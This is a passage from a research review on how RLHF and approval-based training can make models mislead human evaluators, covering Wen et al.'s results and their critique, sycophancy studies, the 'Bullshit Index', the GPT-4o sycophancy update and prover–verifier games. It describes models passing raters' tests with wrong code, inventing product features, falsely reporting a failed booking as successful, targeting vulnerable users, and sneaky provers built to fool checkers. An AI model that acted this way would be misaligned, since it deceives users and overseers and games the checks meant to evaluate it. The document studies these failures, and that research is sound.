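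Before tuning, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a rater wrote. After tuning, they often passed all of the rater's tests, of which there were usually three to five. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters found the logic harder to follow and relied more on testing.

In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and put its main logic in a short, separate function, where a rater could easily find the error. The tuned model's program used nested loops and conditions and passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but it passed all the rater's tests. The rater accepted it and rejected the better program, largely because the better program was easier to read.

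The tuned model made fewer errors that would crash a program on unusual inputs, such as reading past the end of a list. This is a real improvement, even if it also removes a sign that raters often used to decide whether a program was wrong.

### Ruling out careless raters

The results probably don't come from just a few gullible raters. Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models and found that it rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003 for each reading reward and 0.049 for programming, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The programming test had only ten raters.

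Raters also didn't seem to try less hard on the tuned model's answers. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes for both models. Raters on the programming task spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more variety.

In the most useful check, the researchers retrained the models with the true reward, given only for correct options and programs that passed every test, and had raters judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. This compares outcome-based reinforcement learning directly with training on a stand-in for human judgement. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the stand-in.

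On the reading task, the model trained on the true reward wrote unconvincing arguments, and raters often said they weren't sure. That reward didn't encourage good explanations. On the programming task, raters became more confident and better calibrated. So rewarding correctness misled raters less, but it didn't reliably make the reasoning useful to them.

### The probe that did no better than chance

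A model's internal activations might reveal errors that people can't spot. Anthropic researchers had built a simple probe from a model's activations on true and false answers to questions about itself, such as whether it was a helpful AI. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe scores a new response by how far its activations lie along that direction. It achieved a near-perfect AUROC of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

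Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their tuned model, replacing the simple direction with a small neural network. They searched over layers and training settings, but the best result was not much better than guessing. They conclude that a method's success on deliberately deceptive models is a poor guide to whether it will catch misleading behavior that arises on its own.

That conclusion seems right, but the activations may still have contained signs of error, because a probe trained on one kind of falsehood may not detect another. Naboulsi found this in Tülu 3 8B. A probe trained on general true and false statements separated them well (AUROC 0.947) but did no better than chance at telling real citations from fabricated ones (0.434). A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from other questions. Wen and colleagues might have got a better result by training on labelled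 examples of their model's own right and wrong answers.

A probe can also fail because the model does not represent its answer as wrong. This possibility became more interesting after other researchers examined the text given to the reading model.

### The reward model never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment. They replicated the result in a narrow sense. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model, the training reward again rose while accuracy slipped.

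But their tuned models each gave a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The supervised checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time. If a model chooses B whatever the story is, the story details cited in its argument can't be what led it to that choice. The arguments in these runs were therefore unfaithful as well as unreliable.

The code suggested two causes. First, the reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the story, they couldn't check a quotation or tell which option was right. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the stories.

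Second, the language model received only about 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so the researchers had to shorten some stories, but not by nearly this much. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. These classifications are probably reliable, since GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full text.

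Together, these two problems leave the model with little to learn except persuasion. It usually can't work out the right answer, and it isn't reliably rewarded when it guesses correctly. It can still raise its score by writing a more convincing argument, and it isn't penalized for inventing quotations because the reward model has no text to check them against. Under these conditions, one would expect the fabricated evidence that made the study so striking.

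The check with the true reward couldn't have revealed the problem with the reward models, because it didn't use them. Correctness on the reading task improved under the true reward. If those runs used the same shortened stories, the language model could learn to do somewhat better than guessing from the text it had. In that case, leaving the story out of the reward models' input may have done more harm than shortening it in the language model's.

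### Running the reading task with the full story

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in about 128,000 tokens, and had the model reason before choosing an option instead of afterwards. They rewrote the reward model's prompt so that it judges whether the answer is correct and is told which quotations match the story word for word.

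| Reading task, general reward | Accuracy before and after RLHF | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | about 52% → 50% | Yes |
| New model and prompts, story still missing or cut | stayed near chance | No |
| New model and prompts, full story | 49% → 72% | No |

With the full story, training reward and accuracy rose together. The training curves show slightly different figures, with accuracy rising from 36% to 70%. Guessing between two answers should be right about half the time, so accuracy probably started low because many responses early in training ran out of space before giving an answer.

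This is good evidence that RLHF can improve accuracy on this task when the judge has the text. The reason the reward hacking disappeared is less clear. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. But in the middle row of the table, the reward hacking was gone even though the information was still missing. So the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, and the researchers didn't test these separately. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

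Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall. In the original study it fell by only about two points, which could easily be noise. Wen and colleagues were worried because approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, and that would also be true of a model whose reward climbs while its accuracy stays at chance.

The larger gap is that nobody showed the new model's answers to people. Even at 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of the answers are wrong, and raters might find the arguments for those answers more convincing than the starting model's. Their false positive rate could then rise even if their overall accuracy improved because the model was right more often. Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three settings, although the task-specific reward model was missing the story too and they see no reason to expect it to behave differently.

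### Was the missing information part of the design?

Wen and colleagues told the critics that the reward models' flaws were intrinsic to the design. People evaluating a model often have limited information. A rater with a few minutes can't check a long article, so a judge without the article can simulate that rater. The first author added that the judges in the earlier debate study hadn't seen the full stories either.

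Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. They also say that the paper never mentions the missing passage. This is nearly right, although a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. The table also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so a reader would have had little reason to take the omission literally.

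The defence works better for the reward model than for the language model, because many real judges have to assess claims they can't check. Shortening the story for the language model limits the information the model has, not the information the judge has, so it has nothing to do with human evaluation. A sensible developer would also show the judge a passage that the user supplied.

Whether the result was "unintended" depends partly on the definition. Nobody trained the model on deceptive examples or asked it to deceive. But the original paper contrasts its methods with those of studies that used brittle rewards, and a reward model that has no access to the story is pretty brittle. Other researchers accepted this contrast without questioning it. *The Policy Cliff*, for example, presents the result as a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF pipelines. The experiment with the general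 reward model doesn't support a claim that broad.

### The programming result is harder to dismiss

Chandna and colleagues found some similar problems in the code for the programming experiment but didn't rerun the training. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's 384-token input limit and lost their endings. The model's programs also had to fit within 384 tokens, which may have encouraged it to write dense code that people find hard to read.

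This could explain part of the loss of readability, but it doesn't so easily explain why the tuned model's wrong programs passed the raters' tests. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to pass easy tests because the training reward checked two of them, and the raters also checked a few easy tests. The model improved on the part of correctness that the judge could check.

The reward came from running the code, so the training was closer to outcome-based reinforcement learning with an incomplete check and wasn't strictly preference tuning. The lesson may therefore apply to any training on code that is checked with weak automatic tests. When the researchers used all the tests instead, correctness rose and raters' confidence became a better guide to it. The evidence would be much more convincing with more than ten raters.

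### When the judge can't check

After the critique, the study still supports the narrower claim that training against a judge that can't check correctness can make wrong answers more convincing to people who can check only a little. Raters in the study accepted more wrong answers even though they had the passage, which the reward model did not. The study doesn't show how often ordinary preference tuning creates these conditions.

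A later human study supports the narrower claim, using models that had the relevant facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. Llama 3.1 70B played both the customer and the judge. In one version, it chose between two assistants straight after the conversation. In the other, it first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

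In simulated tests during training, immediate feedback steadily raised customers' satisfaction while their actual benefit fell. One model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two products had 8K resolution, when neither did. The model had been given the correct information, so it wasn't guessing as the QuALITY model often had to.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO. Participants rated the assistant before and after they learned whether their purchase met the requirements, and buyers could return the item. Utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid.

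| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought. Their first ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback had no significant correlation with utility, so satisfaction was a poor guide to whether its advice was good. The correlation was significant for the other assistant. Liang and colleagues therefore show that changing what the judge sees can make people's approval more informative, much as describing the hidden cue to the reward model helped in the Math Book experiment.

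The study is also limited because its training preferences came from a language model, not from people, and participants chose from a few set questions with prewritten answers. The human part compares two tuned models and doesn't include the model from before tuning. It also concerns factual claims about products, so it can't show what happens to longer reasoning. Measuring rater accuracy on maths solutions, where readers can in principle check every step, needs separate experiments.

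Feedback from users may be riskier than feedback from hired raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has produced manipulation in practice, but doubt how far this applies to standard training on annotators' judgements. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al.) found that models could learn to identify and target users vulnerable to manipulation while behaving properly with everyone else. Safety training and filtering with another language model helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

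However, hired raters aren't always reliable about their own judgements. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose between texts, and the researcher secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. The experiment didn't measure the effect of tuning, but it suggests that asking raters to review their choices may not catch many bad labels.

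The usual test of a reward model, how often it picks the preferred answer of a pair, may not detect them either. Wu corrupted increasing shares of the preference labels used to train several small reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the models' scores on this test.

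## Sycophancy and indifference to truth in models tuned for approval

An assistant that invents an 8K television is telling the customer what they want to hear. This is a form of sycophancy, the term researchers use for seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake or praising weak work. On average, the preference data used in tuning reward agreement only slightly, and they also reward truth. Whether tuning makes a model more sycophantic seems to depend largely on who gives the feedback and how much they can check.

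### What preference data reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants were more positive about an argument if the user said they liked it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers with "Are you sure?"

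To see whether human feedback encourages this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and how well they matched the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted which answer people had chosen:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

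Here *φ_i* is +1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal, and *α_i* is the weight of that feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

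Users are often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separated claims by whether they deserved agreement. A Gemini model graded how much each answer agreed with the user. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment annotators |
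|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits the crowdworker data reasonably well but the Chatbot Arena data less well, because the largest gap in Chatbot Arena is for moral claims that the grader considered invalid. The three datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the people judging them.

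### Convincing mistakes and cautious truths

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the user, corrected the user in a sentence, or corrected the user and explained why. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

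The 95% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because a flat denial isn't a very useful reply and each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. The 45% figure is more worrying because the correction included an explanation. The test shows what could happen with a model that is very good at defending mistakes.

Raters may also mistake confidence for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers checked 300 of the answers more carefully and found that crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and more of them in the assertive answers. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than the models' usual ones, apparently because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained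 more.

Assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had tuned on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but it is weak because the models differed in many other ways.

Reward models still have the bias towards confident answers that Leng and colleagues found. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the state of the art. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty. Adding that admission to the right answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it by an average of 22.6%.

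Fein and colleagues then had the user suggest a wrong answer, using only questions where the reward model had scored the right answer highest without a suggestion. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Ignorance of the right answer can't explain this. One of the newer models favoured the wrong answer 58% of the time, so the problem is not confined to old reward models.

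Removing one direction from the reward model's internal activations reduced the bias against uncertainty fairly easily. The same method didn't work well for sycophancy, because it also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right. Fixing one bias may also affect others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that a model trained to exploit only a reward model's preference for length also becomes more sycophantic, and that a model trained to exploit only its preference for sycophancy also writes longer responses.

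### How training can amplify a small preference

A weak preference for agreement can still have a large effect after optimisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with its factor of exp(*r*/*β*), to agreement. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and the model agrees with it in a share *p* of its answers before tuning. The share afterwards is

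$$p' = \frac{p\,M_1}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}$$

where *M*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/*β*) over answers that agree with the user, and *M*₀ is the average over answers that don't. Sycophancy rises on that prompt exactly when *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀.

Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2. With *β* = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, which raises the rate from 20% to 65%. If raters instead favoured the correction 55% of the time, the rate would fall to about 3%. The small average gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found are therefore not very reassuring on their own.

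The exponential also weights the highest scores heavily, so a few unusually persuasive agreeing answers can raise the rate of agreement even if agreeing answers score worse on average. But if a model never agrees with the false belief before tuning, this process has no agreeing answers to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions with a user's mistake added. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A checkpoint trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT predecessor.

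The results for Claude 2 were more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N selection with its reward model reduced how often the model accepted a user's wrong answer or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give biased feedback on users' work. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

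Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop tuning from making agreement more common. The penalty is *β* log(*M*₁/*M*₀) when *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀, which comes to 0.2 in the example. To apply it, a developer would need a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. The researchers haven't tested the penalty in training.

Sycophancy can persist when AI judges replace human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When Llama 3.2 3B was trained with judges using these instructions, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values and 37.9% with a neutral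 judge. The effect was consistent but small, even though the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it.

### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, argue that sycophancy is only one form of a broader problem. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't. Their Bullshit Index measures how weakly a model's claims depend on what it treats as true:

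$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The model's "belief" in a statement is the probability it gives to the statement being true when asked separately in a multiple-choice format. The average belief is *μ*₁ for statements the model claims are true and *μ*₀ for statements it claims are false. The standard deviation of the beliefs is *σ_p*, and *q* is the share of statements the model claims are true. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1.

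Suppose a sales assistant gives 50 product features a 90% chance of being present and another 50 a 10% chance. If it claims that only the likely features are present, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims 40 of the unlikely ones, *r* falls to about 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. If it always claimed the opposite of what it believed, *r* would be −1 and the index would again be 0, so a low index doesn't by itself mean that a model is honest.

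The main test reused the simulated marketplace and the models from Liang and colleagues' shopping study, so the training feedback again came from a language model. For the cheapest of three products, the researchers varied whether the assistant's information listed the requested feature as present, absent or unspecified. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

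| Information given to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B showed a similar pattern. Its Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, which Liang and colleagues interpret as the model becoming less committed to reporting the truth without becoming much more confused about it. The index may be a little unreliable here, because preference tuning can distort the multiple-choice probabilities used to measure belief. The table doesn't depend on those probabilities, since the assistant contradicted facts that were in its prompt.

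Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading speech. The table shows how much each increased after RLHF, both in the marketplace and on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles.

| Kind of speech | What it means | Marketplace | BullshitEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with little substance | +39.8 points | +9.4 points |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | +26.8 points | +9.9 points |
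| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | +57.8 points | +7.9 points |
| Unverified claims | Assertions without evidence | +55.6 points | +9.4 points |

The much smaller increases on BullshitEval suggest that some of the behaviour carried over to other tasks, but most of it was specific to the marketplace. Paltering also became more harmful. In a regression, its estimated effect on customers' utility, which ranges from −1 to 1, went from −0.49 before RLHF to −0.89 after. An advert palters if it mentions a fund's strong returns but omits its high risks, and checking each sentence wouldn't reveal the problem.

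These categories are subjective. OpenAI's o3-mini assigned the labels. It matched the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time, but the judges barely agreed with one another. The false claims about product features are better evidence, because the researchers knew what information the assistant had.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

The shopping study by Liang and colleagues found far less regret when the training feedback came after a simulated outcome, and the theory behind the method explains why. A customer who rates an assistant immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. The two kinds of feedback estimate different quantities:

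$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here *s* is the true situation, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and *U*(*s*) is how much the customer benefits. *b* represents the customer's beliefs after the conversation. The distribution *P* comes from a simulation that doesn't take the assistant's claims into account.

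Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and a particular television has a 50% chance of being suitable. An assistant that convinces the customer the chance is 95% raises the customer's estimate of the expected value from 0 to 0.9 and earns a better immediate rating, but the expected value in hindsight is still 0. Rating the assistant on simulated outcomes can remove the incentive to exaggerate even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the assistant can't influence it.

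The benefit partly carried over to tasks outside shopping. On the TrustLLM benchmark, Llama 3 8B's average score for avoiding hallucinations was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback. The effect on sycophancy was smaller. The benchmark's sycophancy score, where lower is better, was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after immediate feedback, and 0.667 after hindsight feedback.

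Hindsight works best when a decision has a clear result that a judge can understand. It is less obvious how it would help with a mathematical argument, where the relevant result is whether the argument is right, and somebody would still have to check that.

### Paid annotators, users and the GPT-4o update

Paid annotators and users have different reasons for liking an answer. Annotators follow instructions and often judge replies to someone else's question, while users judge replies to their own, usually with a quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to favour a reply that shares it. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so people who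 hold them might choose the agreeing reply more often than those crowdworkers did.

User feedback may have contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

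Most of the tests before launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users had responded well. It changed the model's system prompt two days after the launch and began withdrawing the update the next day.

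Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". This sounds much like the problem Liang and colleagues describe. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its account of the causes an early assessment. It published no experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward. The case is better evidence that user approval can be a poor launch test than that thumbs-up ratings alone caused the sycophancy.

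Williams et al. isolated user feedback more cleanly, but with simulated users. They trained a safety-tuned Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in several settings. In one, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the trip.

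The model learned to target vulnerable users in simulated therapy conversations, even when they made up only 2% of users. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better. A developer relying on those tests might not have noticed the manipulation.

### Does approval change the reasoning or only the tone?

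Most of this evidence concerns agreement, factual claims or tone. The main problem with the GPT-4o update was flattery and validation, and OpenAI's account doesn't discuss written reasoning. The marketplace assistant's false claims usually needed no argument. Hosking and colleagues come closest to testing legibility, since they measured whether people noticed errors, but they varied the tone with an instruction rather than through training.

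Liang and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by asking already trained models to think step by step before answering BullshitEval questions. Empty rhetoric and paltering became more common, rising by 20.9 and 11.5 points respectively in GPT-4o-mini. Weasel words became less common in most models. Unverified claims rose by 16.4 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

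So a chain of thought doesn't reliably make answers more truthful. But this experiment compares prompts, not models before and after preference tuning. Many of the scenarios also include instructions to promote something, such as a used car with engine misfires, so longer reasoning may simply have made the model better at promoting it.

Williams et al. provide more direct evidence about reasoning. They trained models on user feedback, then gave them a hidden scratchpad to reason in before replying. The models sometimes wrote what looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often they produced distorted arguments for the behaviour that training had rewarded, such as reasons why harmful advice was good advice. Williams et al. call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The models had not written out any reasoning during training, so rewarding their answers was enough to affect the reasoning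 they produced later.

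## Grade-school maths solutions trained to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded checkability directly, whereas the sycophancy experiments rewarded models for pleasing a judge. They trained a large OpenAI model to write maths solutions that a much smaller model could check, then tested whether people could check them too. The trained model solved many more problems than before, and people with 45 seconds per solution judged its work about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. A model rewarded only for correct answers solved even more problems, but people found its solutions much harder to judge.

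This training used no human preferences, so it doesn't show what ordinary preference fine-tuning does. One variant comes closer because it rewarded the model only for convincing the checker, but it had no clear benefit for human readers.

### What happened when only correct answers counted

Kirchner and colleagues started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had received only light supervised tuning on maths. They used problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. As a baseline, they trained the model using PPO with a reward for correct final answers.

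Accuracy rose a lot, but the solutions grew longer as the model began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. The reward did not depend on the working, so only a small penalty for drifting from the starting model helped keep it readable. DeepSeek later reported unreadable reasoning in R1-Zero, which also learned mainly from rewards for correct answers.

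To measure legibility, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, without scratch paper or a calculator. They excluded four whose judgements were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements in all. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each model, so accepting more solutions would not by itself raise anyone's accuracy. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, and took longer to judge them. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to be able to check the solution.

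The scoring method may exaggerate the decline. The contractors had to judge the whole solution, but the researchers counted a solution as right if its final answer was right. A contractor who spotted a real mistake in a solution that still reached the right answer would therefore have been marked wrong.

### Completeness and soundness

The training method is a version of the prover–verifier game, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. A prover writes a solution, and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept it. The prover's solutions are checkable if the pair has completeness and soundness, two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts those solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same model family that is trying to fool it.

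Soundness requires more than a low false positive rate on a model's ordinary mistakes, because it also covers the most deceptive mistakes such a model could make. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, completeness and soundness both hold if and only if the players are in equilibrium in a game where the verifier commits to its strategy first. Real language models don't meet those assumptions, so in practice the researchers look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts its correct solutions and resists a limited set of attacks.

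### One round of the game

In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problems, using the Bradley–Terry loss that developers use for reward models. The "preferred" solution in each pair is the correct one, so the verifier learns to judge correctness rather than taste. An extra term in the loss keeps its scores centred near zero.

The researchers then use PPO to train the prover, a single model that plays one of two roles depending on its prompt. The helpful role is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do. The researchers add these solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, then restart both models from their original weights. The next verifier therefore learns to reject wrong solutions that convinced the previous one.

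Let *V* be the verifier's score for a solution, and *V*′ that score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. The table shows the rewards for four invented solutions with an average score of 0.5.

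| Solution | *V* | *V*′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very convincing | 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Right, fairly convincing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

Training penalises the helpful prover most for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as convincing. It also penalises correct solutions that the verifier rates as less convincing than average, which discourages correct but confusing work.

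Oddly, in the sneaky role, the formula gives −0.5 to a fairly convincing right solution and −1 to an unconvincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately, to put convincingness ahead of playing the assigned role. They also tried a stricter reward, with a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit the role, but it worked less well. The two roles developed recognisably different styles and kept them throughout training, so the verifier could probably separate right from wrong by style without learning to check the maths.

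### Legibility kept at a cost in accuracy

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, the contractors did about as well as they had with the starting model's solutions. The game therefore made solutions more legible than those from its early rounds or from the correctness-only model, but not more legible than those from the model before any reinforcement learning.

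According to OpenAI, the game raised accuracy half as much as training only for correct answers did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracy of 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, but they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

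The verifier became harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training separate sneaky provers to attack the verifier from each round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack within 8,000 training steps succeeded after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, it remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

The results depended on the difference in size between the prover and the verifier. Training went much the same way when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak prover that repeatedly wrote that it would "define some useful concepts" and then gave a wrong answer. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest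 that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they did not tune the settings for each size.

### Sneaky solutions that people missed

Some early sneaky solutions were absurd. One answer to a question about leftover lemonade contained speculation about the seller's motives and relatives. Later solutions usually contained a single small flaw. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that error, so the solution rounds up to four gallons and gets $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

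People also seemed to find the later sneaky solutions harder to catch, as their accuracy was fairly high at first but fell over the rounds. If so, the game made the prover better at fooling people as well as making the verifier harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such a prover to write flawed solutions for training models that look for errors, but it could equally produce misleading solutions for anyone who wanted them.

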